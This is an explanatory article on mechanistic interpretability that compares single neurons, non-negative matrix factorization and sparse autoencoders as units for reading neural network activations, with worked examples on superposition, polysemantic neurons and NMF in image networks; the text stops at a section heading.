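# Neurons, non-negative matrix factorization and sparse autoencoders as ways to find interpretable features in neural networks

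## What does it mean to choose units for a network's activations?

Neurons, non-negative matrix factorization and sparse autoencoders are three ways of dividing a neural network's internal state into parts that a person can study one at a time. A neural network is a program made of layers of simple arithmetic units. A training procedure adjusts the network's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers, until the outputs are correct. Because nobody writes the rules by hand, even the network's makers cannot read the resulting program. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out what the numbers inside a network stand for and how the network computes with them.

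*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes reverse engineering a neural network in three steps. Researchers break the network into parts, guess what each part does, and test the guess. Dividing the network badly undermines the later steps, and it isn't obvious how to divide it. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares understanding a network's internal state to reading the memory of a computer program without its source code. An engineer has to work out which stretches of memory belong together as one variable before asking what any variable means.

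### Vectors, axes and directions

Each neuron in a layer outputs one number for a given input, called its activation. The activations of the whole layer, in a fixed order, form a vector. A language model computes a separate vector for every token (a word or piece of a word), and an image network computes one for every position in the image. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), an article on image networks, describes a layer as a cube of numbers in which two dimensions give the position in the image and the third lists the detectors that the network applies at every position. The activation vector for a position is the column of numbers at that position.

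A layer's activation vector is also a point in activation space, which has one axis per neuron. For a layer of two neurons, this space is a plane. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) decomposes a layer of 512 neurons, whose activation space has 512 dimensions. Nobody can explore such a space point by point, because even if each neuron could only be on or off, the layer would have about 10¹⁵⁴ possible states. Researchers hope that the space splits into parts that can be understood separately, so that they can describe it with a few hundred or a few thousand meanings instead of listing every state.

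Researchers usually look for directions to use as units. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, such as 0.8 of neuron A and 0.6 of neuron B. Moving along this direction raises both neurons' activations in that proportion. Each neuron's axis is also a direction, with all the weight on that neuron, but almost all directions combine multiple neurons.

Some directions carry meaning. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) cites a well-known result on word embeddings, the vectors that encode individual words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen", so gender seems to have its own direction. The paper also gives a reason to expect networks to represent concepts as directions. A neuron in the next layer begins by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, which can pick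 out a direction in a single step, whereas information in a more complicated form would take several layers to retrieve. This argument makes such representations likely but not certain. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), allows that some concepts may occupy curved surfaces of a few dimensions, which no single direction would capture.

### Where the neurons sit in a language model

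Modern language models are transformers. A transformer alternates attention layers, which move information between tokens, with multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which work on each token's vector separately. An MLP layer does three things with its input vector h.

1. It expands h, multiplying it by a matrix W₁ and adding a constant vector b₁. The result typically has four times as many numbers as h.
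2. It applies a nonlinearity σ to each of those numbers separately. The simplest one, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. What comes out are the activations of the layer's neurons.
3. It projects the activations back down to the size of h with a second matrix W₂, and adds a constant b₂.

The output of an MLP layer is W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂. Newer models such as Llama 3 have gated MLP layers, which multiply two expanded vectors together element by element. These layers still have a wide middle stage that contains neurons.

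The vector h comes from the residual stream. Each MLP or attention layer adds its output to h and passes on the sum, so at any depth the residual stream is the token's original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself; every layer reads from it and writes to it through matrix multiplications. The stream has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, 25 MLP layers have already written to it, with a hundred neurons in total for each of its dimensions.

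### Why the neurons' axes are special

Suppose we replace every vector h in a network's residual stream with Mh, where M is an invertible matrix such as a rotation. We also multiply M into every matrix that writes to the stream and M⁻¹ into every matrix that reads from it. Each MLP layer then computes W₁M⁻¹Mh, which equals W₁h. Leaving aside the rescaling step before each layer, the network's outputs are unchanged, even though every coordinate of the stream now holds a different number. So no single coordinate can have had a meaning that the computation depended on.

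Rotating the activations and later undoing the rotation doesn't work in the middle of an MLP layer, because the nonlinearity acts on each number separately. Suppose a layer has two neurons whose values before the nonlinearity are (1, −1). ReLU turns them into (1, 0). If the pair is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes roughly (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Rotating back then gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0), so the neurons' axes can't be replaced with other axes without changing the network.

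Researchers use the term privileged basis for a set of axes that the architecture singles out in this way. In the transformers that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues describe, MLP activations have a privileged basis but the residual stream does not. The nonlinearity also encourages features to line up with neurons during training, because it can switch off a property below a threshold without affecting anything else only if that property has a neuron to itself. Olah likens this to computer processors, whose instructions act on whole bytes, which favors keeping related information within a byte. Even so, many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions.

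Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tested the claim about the residual stream directly in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. They trained a transformer whose rescaling step does not depend on the choice of axes, then multiplied a random rotation into all the matrices that read from or write to the stream. The model's average prediction error was about 3.02 before the rotation, and the rotation changed it by far less than the difference between two models trained from different random starting points.

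They had set out, however, to explain why certain residual-stream coordinates in large transformers carry values up to twenty times larger than any other, as Tim Dettmers had found. In their own 200-million-parameter model, a typical layer had 20 to 60 such outlier coordinates out of 1,280. If features pointed in arbitrary directions, large values would spread out over all the coordinates. The outliers remained when they replaced the rescaling step, so that step was not the cause. Transformers didn't need the outliers either, since models with random rotations built in between the layers and the stream trained just as well without them. They tentatively attribute the outliers to Adam, a common training algorithm that adjusts the size of each weight's updates separately and therefore works axis by axis. Training can thus make some residual-stream axes special even though the model's computation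 doesn't need them to be.

Single neurons are therefore candidate units only inside MLP layers. In the residual stream, researchers have to find directions by other means. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier work used the MLP layer's output as its neuron baseline. That output comes after the projection back down to the residual stream, where the axes are no longer privileged.

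### One formula for all three methods

Whichever units a researcher chooses, the description of a layer takes the same form. Bricken and colleagues write it, in essence, as

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here x is the activation vector on some input, b is a vector, and each dᵢ is a direction of length one. Both b and the directions are the same for every input. The number fᵢ(x) is how strongly the direction dᵢ is present on that input. The full set of directions is the dictionary, and it is overcomplete if it has more directions than the space has dimensions. Strictly, a basis has exactly as many directions as the space has dimensions, but the interpretability literature uses the word loosely for any dictionary.

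Reading the layer neuron by neuron is the simplest case. The constant b is zero, the directions are the axes, the strengths are the activations themselves, and the approximation is exact. It might seem that this settles the matter in favour of neurons, since no approximation can do better than exact. It doesn't, and two neurons are enough to see why. Say that on some input they output 4 and 3. In the neuron basis,

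(4, 3) = 4 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1)

Turn both axes by about 37 degrees and the same vector becomes

(4, 3) = 5 × (0.8, 0.6) + 0 × (−0.6, 0.8)

Both lines are exactly true. The first describes the vector as two things, each present to a fair degree, and the second describes it as one thing, strongly present. Other vectors can be rewritten exactly too. For example, (1, 7) is 5 × (0.8, 0.6) + 5 × (−0.6, 0.8). Any two directions that don't lie along the same line can rebuild every point in the plane, so infinitely many bases have a reconstruction error of zero, and we can't use the error to decide which of them is right.

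An overcomplete dictionary adds a further ambiguity, because fixing the directions no longer fixes their strengths. If the dictionary contains (0.8, 0.6) as well as the two neuron axes, then (4, 3) can also be written as 2.5 × (0.8, 0.6) + 2 × (1, 0) + 1.5 × (0, 1), or as infinitely many other mixtures.

A method therefore needs some preference besides accuracy. It might forbid negative numbers, or favour sparse descriptions, in which only a few directions are active at once. The sparsest description of (4, 3) would be 5 × (0.8, 0.6). But if most of the layer's vectors looked like (4, 0) and (0, 3), the same preference would favour the neuron axes. The preference is an assumption about how networks store information. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) states that training a sparse autoencoder shows that a sparse and accurate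 basis exists for the training data, but leaves open whether other bases would do as well. The paper also cites proofs that nobody can recover hidden variables from unlabelled data without extra assumptions.

### Two meanings of "feature"

Much confusion in this literature comes from the word "feature". It can mean a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in Arabic script", or a direction that some method has returned, together with its strengths. Joshi and colleagues count four uses among interpretability researchers: a single neuron, a direction in activation space, an element of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, and a node in a diagram of the network's computation. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) avoids this confusion by giving separate names to the pattern in the input, the vector that encodes it, and the number that measures how far it is present.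 It is clearer to use "feature" for the property and "learned feature" for what a method returns.

It is hard to define which properties of the input count as features. Elhage, Hume and colleagues considered counting any function of the input, but that would make "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat", when it seems to be an arbitrary mixture of two real features. Counting only properties that humans understand would exclude any that a protein-folding network might have discovered and chemists have not. They settled, loosely, on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admitted that this definition is slightly circular. Barez and colleagues add a causal requirement. The structure that encodes a concept must help to predict when the concept is present, and changing that structure must change the model's behaviour accordingly.

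No definition of a feature guarantees that the features a method learns match those in the network. A method will return a dictionary for any vectors it receives, even meaningless ones. A learned feature may blend two properties, or several learned features may each capture part of the same property. The network may not even have definite features to match. Bricken and colleagues asked whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, but they did not take a side.

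### Three candidates and three tests

Single neurons are the units the architecture already provides, each a direction along one axis, and using them takes no extra computation. Non-negative matrix factorization approximates a table of activations as the product of two smaller tables that contain no negative numbers. This yields a small set of neuron groups, and *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* computed a new set for each image. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns to reconstruct each activation vector from a few directions in a large dictionary. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions for their 512 neurons.

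We can't choose between these units by how well they reconstruct the activations, so we need other evidence. One test is whether people can understand the units. Someone describes what the inputs that activate a direction have in common, and we check whether the description holds for new inputs. Passing this test is not enough, because a direction can track a property that the model never uses.

Researchers test whether the model uses the units by removing a direction's contribution (ablation) or adding to it (steering) and observing how the output changes. Bricken and colleagues want the change to match the direction's description, so strengthening an "Arabic script" direction should make Arabic text more likely. They also want the dictionary as a whole to account for a significant part of what the layer does.

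The remaining test is whether researchers find the same units when they rerun the method from a different random start or apply it to a second network trained on similar data. A unit that disappears on a rerun depended partly on the first run's random start. If it reappears, it may reflect the network or its training data, but it may also reflect a bias in the method.

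## Why might single neurons be the wrong units?

Some neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things. In InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Bricken and colleagues found a neuron in their small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and call neurons that respond to only one thing monosemantic.

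Polysemantic neurons make it hard to interpret a network one neuron at a time. When the citation neuron is active, the text could be any of four kinds, and we can only tell which by looking at other neurons. Barez and colleagues also apply their causal requirement to polysemantic neurons, so changing such a neuron's activation must change the model's behaviour on each of the unrelated concepts.

### What the strongest examples hide

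The obvious way to find out what a neuron responds to is to run a lot of text through the model and list the passages that activate the neuron most. This can make a polysemantic neuron look monosemantic. Suppose a neuron's activation reaches 10 on citations but never exceeds 6 on Korean text. If at least twenty citations activate it above 6, the top twenty passages will all be citations, and the list won't show that the neuron also responds to Korean.

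Rare properties are especially easy to miss. Only 0.13% of the tokens in Bricken and colleagues' training data were in Arabic script. When they searched every neuron's top twenty examples for Arabic, they found only one, on a neuron whose other examples were eighteen passages in English and one in Cyrillic. Yet their sparse autoencoder found a direction in the layer that responds to Arabic script, and 27 neurons have a weight of at least 0.1 in that direction. The neuron whose activations follow the direction most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part. Seeing such a mixture requires sampling a neuron's weak and moderate activations as well as its strongest.

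### Superposition in a toy model

The superposition hypothesis holds that a layer represents more features than it has neurons. If so, some features must share neurons, which would make those neurons polysemantic. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues tested whether a network would represent features this way. They used synthetic data with known features, because nobody knows the true features of a real language model.

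Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. A feature is absent (zero) with probability S, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the n numbers into a shorter list h of m numbers and then rebuild them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the direction that represents one feature in the smaller space. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, weighted by an importance that the experimenters chose for each feature.

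One experiment used a network with 20 features of decreasing importance and only 5 dimensions. When every feature was always present, the network stored the 5 most important features at right angles and did not represent the other 15. As the features became rarer, the network stored more than 5, but their directions overlapped. The less important features overlapped first. At moderate rarity, they formed pairs pointing in exactly opposite directions, and at greater rarity the arrangements became more complicated. In a two-dimensional network, five equally important features, each present 5% of the time, formed a regular pentagon.

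A version of the network without the final ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions, however rare they were.

### Why rarity makes overlap cheap

The smallest case has two features and one dimension. The network can keep the first feature and ignore the second, or it can store the two in opposite directions, so that h = x₁ − x₂. It can then recover the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). When only one feature is present, the estimate of the other would be negative, and the ReLU sets it to zero. Errors occur only when both features are present.

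We can calculate the error from each choice if the features matter equally and we leave out the constants b. Let p be the probability that a feature is present. Ignoring the second feature gives an average squared error of p/3, because the average of x² is 1/3 when x is uniformly random between 0 and 1. Sharing the dimension gives p²/3. The two errors are equal at p = 1. At p = 0.01, sharing gives a hundredth of the error, because each feature appears in one input in a hundred but both appear together in only one in ten thousand.

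Elhage and colleagues describe this as a balance between the benefit of representing another feature and the interference it causes. In their two-feature experiments, as they varied the features' rarity and importance, the best arrangement changed abruptly from ignoring a feature to either overlapping it with the other or giving it its own dimension.

The same thing can happen with neurons. Take a layer of two neurons that has to represent three features:

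- A = (1, 0)
- B = (0, 1)
- C = (0.71, 0.71)

Neuron 1 fires for features A and C, and neuron 2 fires for features B and C. If the features are unrelated, both neurons are polysemantic. The next layer can still distinguish the features when they occur one at a time. A neuron there that subtracts neuron 2's activation from neuron 1's and applies ReLU gets 1 for A, 0 for B and 0 for C. Another neuron that adds the two activations and subtracts 1 gets 0 for A, 0 for B and about 0.4 for C.

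The arrangement fails when A and B occur together. If each is present at strength 0.71, the vector is (0.71, 0.71), the same as for C alone, and the next layer will respond as it would to C. The harm depends on how often this happens. If each feature appears independently on one token in a thousand, A and B coincide on one token in a million, so (0.71, 0.71) almost always indicates C. Features that exclude each other interfere even less when combined. Bricken and colleagues suggest this is why one of their neurons responds to many languages, since a passage is rarely in two languages at once.

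The two-dimensional example exaggerates the problem, because C has to overlap heavily with both A and B. Larger spaces have room for many directions that are nearly at right angles to each other. Two random directions in a 512-dimensional space typically overlap by about 0.04, compared with 0.71 in the example, and a later neuron can use a threshold to remove the small amount of noise this causes.

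### How far the toy model carries over

These experiments show that superposition can happen in a neural network and that rare features encourage it. They are weaker evidence about language models, because they assumed that the data consisted of separate, rare features, and the network only had to store and rebuild them. The paper also shows small networks computing with features in superposition, but the computation is very simple: taking absolute values. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to occur in real networks too, but were much less sure that the geometry, such as the pentagons, would carry over.

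In their survey, Barez and colleagues still call superposition in large language models a hypothesis. Finding polysemantic neurons doesn't prove it, because they can have other causes. The survey cites 2024 work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though there were enough neurons for every feature to have its own. Finding interpretable directions doesn't prove superposition either, because the methods that look for them can succeed in networks without it.

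### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Bricken and colleagues describe a different cause, which follows from how language models learn. Training lowers the model's cross-entropy loss, which for each token is −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave the correct token. The loss is zero if the model gave the correct token a probability of 1, and ln k if it divided the probability evenly among k tokens that include the correct one.

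A hypothetical model has a single neuron that is either on or off. The data contain four equally common kinds of context, which occur one at a time and each call for a different next token.

1. If the neuron fires for one kind of context, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time. In the other three quarters it has to guess among three tokens. The average loss is ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82.
2. If the neuron fires for two kinds, the model always has to guess between two tokens, whether the neuron is on or off. The average loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

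Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron. This is not superposition, since there are no overlapping directions for a later layer to separate. The neuron's output is identical for the two kinds of context that activate it, so the difference between them is lost. This kind of polysemanticity is worse for an interpreter than the A/B/C kind, because no method that analyses the activations could recover that difference.

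The calculation mattered to Bricken and colleagues because they had hoped to train language models without superposition. They expected such models to perform worse, but thought that even an impractical one would be very useful for research. They forced activations to be sparse, in the extreme case allowing only one neuron to be active at a time. This eliminated superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. They concluded that the approach was fundamentally unworkable for models trained on cross-entropy, and turned to decomposing the activations of ordinary models instead. The objection doesn't apply to a sparse autoencoder, which is trained on squared error, because monosemantic units can do as well as polysemantic ones under that kind of loss, and sometimes better.

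The result in the one-neuron example depends on how many neurons the layer has. With two neurons, of which at most one can be active, the layer has three possible states. The best loss falls to ½ ln 2 ≈ 0.35, and two kinds of context still have to share a state. With three neurons there are four states, so each kind of context can have its own. In this example, then, contexts have to share states because there are too few neurons. Language surely has more distinctions than any layer has neurons, but a much wider layer might remove much of the need to share.

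### Models trained to be sparse

Work since 2025 has reopened the question of whether single neurons are the wrong units. An earlier attempt to make neurons easier to interpret, the softmax linear unit (SoLU) from 2022, is an activation function that lets the most active neurons suppress the rest. According to Barez and colleagues, it produced more monosemantic neurons, but the suppressed neurons still carried mixtures of features at low strength, which a later rescaling step amplified. Anyone who looked only at strong activations would have missed these mixtures.

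A stricter constraint, called TopK, keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, applied it to the hidden state passed between layers, keeping 64 values out of 1,024 or 2,048 in all but the last two layers. The resulting units respond to a narrower range of tokens than those of an ordinary model, and amplifying one that responds to "work" makes the model write about work. But a unit that responds to only a few tokens may still have several meanings, since those tokens could be unrelated.

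The sparse models also performed worse. In the largest model, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rose from 9.33 to 11.63. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice science test, fell from 64% to 33%, where guessing would give about 25%. Takahashi and colleagues consider the loss of ability minor, but these results suggest it is more serious.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) made the connections sparse instead. After every training step they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, until only about one weight in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections can't easily take part in many unrelated computations. They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task they removed as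 much of the network as they could without raising the error above a fixed level. The remaining part was about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models of similar ability.

Many of the remaining neurons had simple meanings. In the quotation-mark task, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double quotation marks and negative for single ones. But some units had other meanings elsewhere in the training data, and in harder tasks concepts were still spread across several units. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition may be useful to a network. They also found that some activation sparsity helped but too much worsened the trade-off between ability and interpretability, which fits Bricken and colleagues' experience. Gao and colleagues' models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of comparable ability.

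Sparse training also makes some individual weights interpretable. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) deleted one weight at a time and had a language model write a short rule for when the deletion mattered. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied and checked on new text whether this repaired the model's predictions. About 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled from Gao and colleagues' model passed this test, as did about 10% in another sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. Most of the weights in the sparse models still have no reliable short description.

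The strongest evidence against Bricken and colleagues' conclusion comes from Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina's *Sparse Transformer* (2026). They combined TopK with very wide layers. Their main model has five MLP layers of 8,192 neurons each, 32 times the width of its residual stream, and only 8 neurons per layer are active on any token. They trained it to predict text from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4.

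To score a neuron, researchers gave a language model the passages that most activate the neuron and asked for a description. The language model then used the description to sort 20 new passages by whether they activate the neuron. Guessing would score 0.5. The sparse model's neurons averaged 0.866, compared with 0.605 for an ordinary model with the same prediction error. An ordinary model with equally wide layers reached 0.667, so width alone doesn't explain the improvement. Among 20 randomly chosen neurons the researchers inspected by hand, one responds to loud noises and another to the moral at the end of a story.

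Making a layer wider seems to make up for having fewer active neurons. Across the 35 models that Korznikov and colleagues trained, layers had to be only about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same prediction error when the number of active neurons fell from 64 to 8. They also trained an ordinary dense layer to imitate a sparse one, and found that each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse neurons. This is superposition in a model of real, though very simple, English, and the researchers knew beforehand which units had been compressed.

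However, a neuron with a second, weaker meaning could still score well, because the descriptions come from the strongest examples and the test also favours strong activations. Children's stories also contain far fewer distinctions than the text that large models learn from. The results don't refute Bricken and colleagues' narrower claim that changes of architecture won't produce a fully monosemantic language model. But they had also given up on sparse models as a research tool, which now looks premature.

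### Hard to read is not the same as unused

Neither superposition nor the cross-entropy argument implies that every neuron is polysemantic. InceptionV1 has neurons that clearly detect curves, and one of the toy models developed both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons, as real networks often do. Elhage and colleagues thought in 2022 that monosemantic neurons were rare in large language models.

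Whether a neuron counts as polysemantic also depends on what people consider related. The neuron that detects both kinds of opening quotation mark responds to two different tokens, but we wouldn't call it polysemantic, because we have the concept of a quotation mark. Some neurons that look like arbitrary mixtures could be responding to a single concept that people have no word for.

A neuron that mixes unrelated features still takes part in the computation, because the next matrix multiplies its activation by the same weights whichever features produced it. A list of neurons can therefore identify the parts of a network that matter for a task, even when the individual neurons are hard to describe. Arora and colleagues found that about a hundred MLP neurons were enough to control a language model's behaviour on a standard test of subject–verb agreement.

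## How does non-negative matrix factorization group neurons into features?

Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) groups neurons that tend to be active together, and one neuron can belong to several groups. For example, InceptionV1 has a neuron that responds to both cat faces and car fronts. It is usually active alongside neurons for fur and eyes when the picture shows a cat, and alongside neurons for wheels and windows when it shows a car.

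### Finding the groups

NMF starts from a table A of activations, with n rows (one per example) and p columns (one per neuron). Every entry must be zero or positive, which ReLU guarantees. The task is to find two smaller tables without negative numbers, Z (n rows and k columns) and D (p rows and k columns), that minimise

‖A − ZDᵀ‖²

This is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries of A and ZDᵀ. Each column of D is a group, and its entries are the weights of the neurons in that group. Each row of Z holds the strengths of the k groups on one example. In the general formula x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ, the columns of D are the directions, the entries of Z are the strengths, and b is zero. The directions don't need to have length one, because doubling a column of D and halving the matching column of Z leaves the product unchanged.

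The researcher chooses the number of groups, k, which is usually much smaller than n or p. If k equaled p, NMF could fit the data perfectly by giving each neuron its own group, so it only reveals something new when k is smaller than p.

Finding the best Z and D exactly is too hard for large tables, so researchers use approximate methods. Lee and Seung, in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, start from positive numbers and repeat two updates:

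Z ← Z × (AD) / (ZDᵀD)

D ← D × (AᵀZ) / (DZᵀZ)

The signs × and / work entry by entry, and letters written side by side are matrix products. If there is one example, A = (4, 2, 0), one group, D = (2, 1, 0), and a current guess of Z = 3 for the strength, then AD is 4 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 10 and ZDᵀD is 3 × (2² + 1²) = 15. The new strength is 3 × 10/15 = 2, which reproduces the example exactly. If the guess had been too low, the fraction would have been above one.

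The updates can't produce negative numbers, because each one multiplies a non-negative entry by a fraction whose top and bottom are sums of products of non-negative numbers. Ordinary gradient descent instead subtracts a small multiple of ZDᵀD − AD from Z, which can make an entry negative. Lee and Seung give each entry its own step size, Z/(ZDᵀD), which turns the subtraction into the multiplication above. These steps aren't small, but Lee and Seung proved that they never increase the error. The procedure can still settle on a worse answer than it would from a different starting point.

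### Why forbidding subtraction tends to produce parts

Suppose an image network divides a picture into four positions and runs three detectors, called channels, at each one. Each channel counts as a neuron here. The first two respond to a dog's fur and ears, and the third responds to grass. NMF with two groups splits the activations as follows.

| Position | Activations | Strength of (2, 1, 0) | Strength of (0, 0, 3) |
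|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 2, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | (2, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 3) | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | (2, 1, 3) | 1 | 1 |

The first group stands for the dog and the second for grass, and position 4 contains both. Apart from changes in order and scale, these are the only two groups that fit the table exactly. A group that is active at position 1 can't include the grass channel, because that channel is zero there and the other group couldn't cancel a positive contribution to it. For the same reason, a group that is active at position 3 can't include either dog channel.

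Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way of summarising a table with a few directions, allows negative numbers but requires the directions to be at right angles to each other. If we leave out the usual first step of subtracting each channel's average, its two directions for this table are proportional to (2, 1, 1) and (−2, −1, 5). They also reproduce every row exactly. Position 1, for example, becomes

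(4, 2, 0) = 5/3 × (2, 1, 1) − 1/3 × (−2, −1, 5)

Both PCA directions include the grass channel, but their contributions cancel at position 1, where that channel is inactive. Neither direction represents the dog or grass. Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk (2018) write in *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery* that this kind of cancellation makes individual PCA directions hard to interpret. PCA and NMF differ in the same way on photographs of faces, where PCA tends to produce ghostly whole faces and NMF produces parts such as noses and mouths.

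Making features interpretable can reduce accuracy. For a given number of directions, PCA achieves the smallest possible squared error, so NMF can at best match it. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) places NMF between PCA and K-means clustering. PCA generally uses all its directions on every example, while K-means assigns each example to exactly one group, so it could not describe position 4 as both dog and grass.

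NMF can also separate the meanings of a polysemantic neuron. Suppose the first of three channels responds only to cats, the second to both cats and cars, and the third only to cars. Positions with activations (2, 2, 0) and (0, 3, 3) then give the groups (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1). The second channel belongs to both groups, and the strength of each group at a position shows which meaning applies there.

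However, forbidding subtraction doesn't guarantee meaningful parts. If the dog picture had contained only the rows (4, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3), the dog and grass groups would still fit exactly, but so would using the two rows as groups, each of which mixes dog and grass. Barez and colleagues note that the factorization is unique under certain assumptions, for instance that every feature appears almost alone in at least one example. Real pictures may not satisfy this. If a dog's ears never appear without its fur, the activations contain no information that would lead NMF to separate them.

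### Grouping the neurons for one image

In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Chris Olah and six colleagues used NMF to show people what GoogLeNet, another name for InceptionV1, detects in a picture. They first considered simpler ways to divide up a layer's block of activations. Displaying the whole activation vector at each position mixes together everything the network detected there. Adding up each channel over the picture hides where it was active. Displaying every channel at every position separately avoids both problems, but leaves the viewer with tens of thousands of numbers. (The article counts each of these as a neuron, so a single channel contributes as many neurons as there are positions.)

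Many channels and positions are active together, and others are hardly active at all, so the researchers expected a much smaller set of groups to capture most of what mattered. They flattened the block into a table like the one above but far larger, with one row per position and one column per channel, and factorized it into a few groups.

Each group has a column in D and a column in Z, and both can be displayed. The column in D is a direction in activation space. The researchers illustrated it with feature visualization, a technique that adjusts an artificial image until it strongly activates the chosen direction. The column in Z contains one number per position, so overlaying these numbers on the picture gives a heat map of where the group is present. A viewer sees a few images with their locations instead of a long list of activations.

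The groups depend on which table NMF factorizes. Activations describe what the network detected. The researchers suggest factorizing gradients to find out what would change the network's output, since a gradient measures how much the output would change if an activation rose slightly. They suggest factorizing attributions to find out what caused the present output. They estimate an attribution by multiplying an activation by its gradient, so a channel with an activation of 4 and a gradient of zero has an attribution of zero, and could be prominent in the activation groups but absent from the attribution groups. Gradients and attributions can be negative, so ordinary NMF can't factorize them without adjustment.

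Factorizing each layer separately also means that the groups in one layer may not combine neatly into those of the next. To try to make them compatible, the researchers started with the later layer's groups and calculated how much each activation in the earlier layer contributed to each group. They then split each earlier activation in proportion to the absolute size of its contributions. For example, an activation of 6 that contributes 2 to one later group and −1 to another becomes two entries, 4 and 2. Factorizing this wider table and then merging the split entries gives groups for the earlier layer that are aligned with the later ones. The method tends to create separate groups when the same channel contributes differently in different places. The researchers were not confident that this was the best formulation and wrote that they wouldn't be surprised if later work superseded it.

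A more basic limit is that the groups for one image would not work well on another, as the researchers state. Separate groups for each image are suitable for explaining one picture, but they don't provide a common set of features for describing the network. A group that looks like "floppy ear" in one photograph has no fixed counterpart in the next, so nobody can check that description against all the images that activate the group.

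The evidence that the groups are meaningful is also weak. The researchers report that NMF groups seemed more independent and more meaningful to them than groups made without the non-negativity constraint, but they did not measure this. They also chose GoogLeNet because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful. The groups may therefore be clear partly because their neurons are, and NMF might work less well on a network whose neurons are harder to interpret.

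### Sharing groups between images

The simplest way to get shared groups is to factorize several images at once. Collins and colleagues stacked the tables of all the images in a set into one long table, with a row for every position in every image. The groups in D are then the same for the whole set, and Z gives a heat map of each group for each image. The method can work with as few as five images.

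The number of groups controls how finely non-negative matrix factorization divides the neurons. In photographs of a gymnast, a single group covered most of the body. Two groups separated the midsection from the limbs, three separated the arms from the legs, and a fourth identified the beam. The method also found matching parts in photographs of pyramids and the Taj Mahal, although neither was among the categories the network had learned to recognise.

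Collins and colleagues also compared the area covered by a single group with a hand-drawn outline of the main object in five sets of photographs. The overlap, as a share of the total area covered by either, ranged from 41% to 65%. The layer's coarse grid of positions partly explains the mismatch, and refining the edges of the heat maps raised the range to 51–76%. The test shows that groups can locate objects, but not whether they do so better than single channels.

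*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) built a dictionary for a whole class of images, such as all those that a network classifies as chain saws. It selected images by the network's prediction rather than the correct label, so that the data would also include images that the network misclassified.

1. Cut the images into random crops and resize each crop to the network's input size.
2. Run the crops through the network and average each channel over all positions, which gives one row of activations per crop.
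3. Factorize the resulting table into a small number of groups.
4. Keep D fixed and, for any new image, find the non-negative strengths that best reproduce its activations.

The last step makes it possible to use the groups on images other than those that produced them. Finding the strengths for a fixed D is also much easier than finding both tables, because the search cannot get stuck in an inferior solution. For the chain saw class, Fel and colleagues obtained groups that seem to correspond to the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk.

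Averaging over a crop discards where in the crop a channel was active. Fel and colleagues recover this information by calculating how each group's strength would respond to changes in the pixels, which requires differentiating through the factorization. This gives a separate heat map for each group, whereas an ordinary heat map shows only which parts of the image mattered. In one example, a network classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. The two most influential groups seemed to represent dirt and ski pants, and their heat maps highlighted the lunar soil and the astronaut's suit. People shovelling snow often wear ski pants, which may explain the error.

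### Splitting a group that is hard to understand

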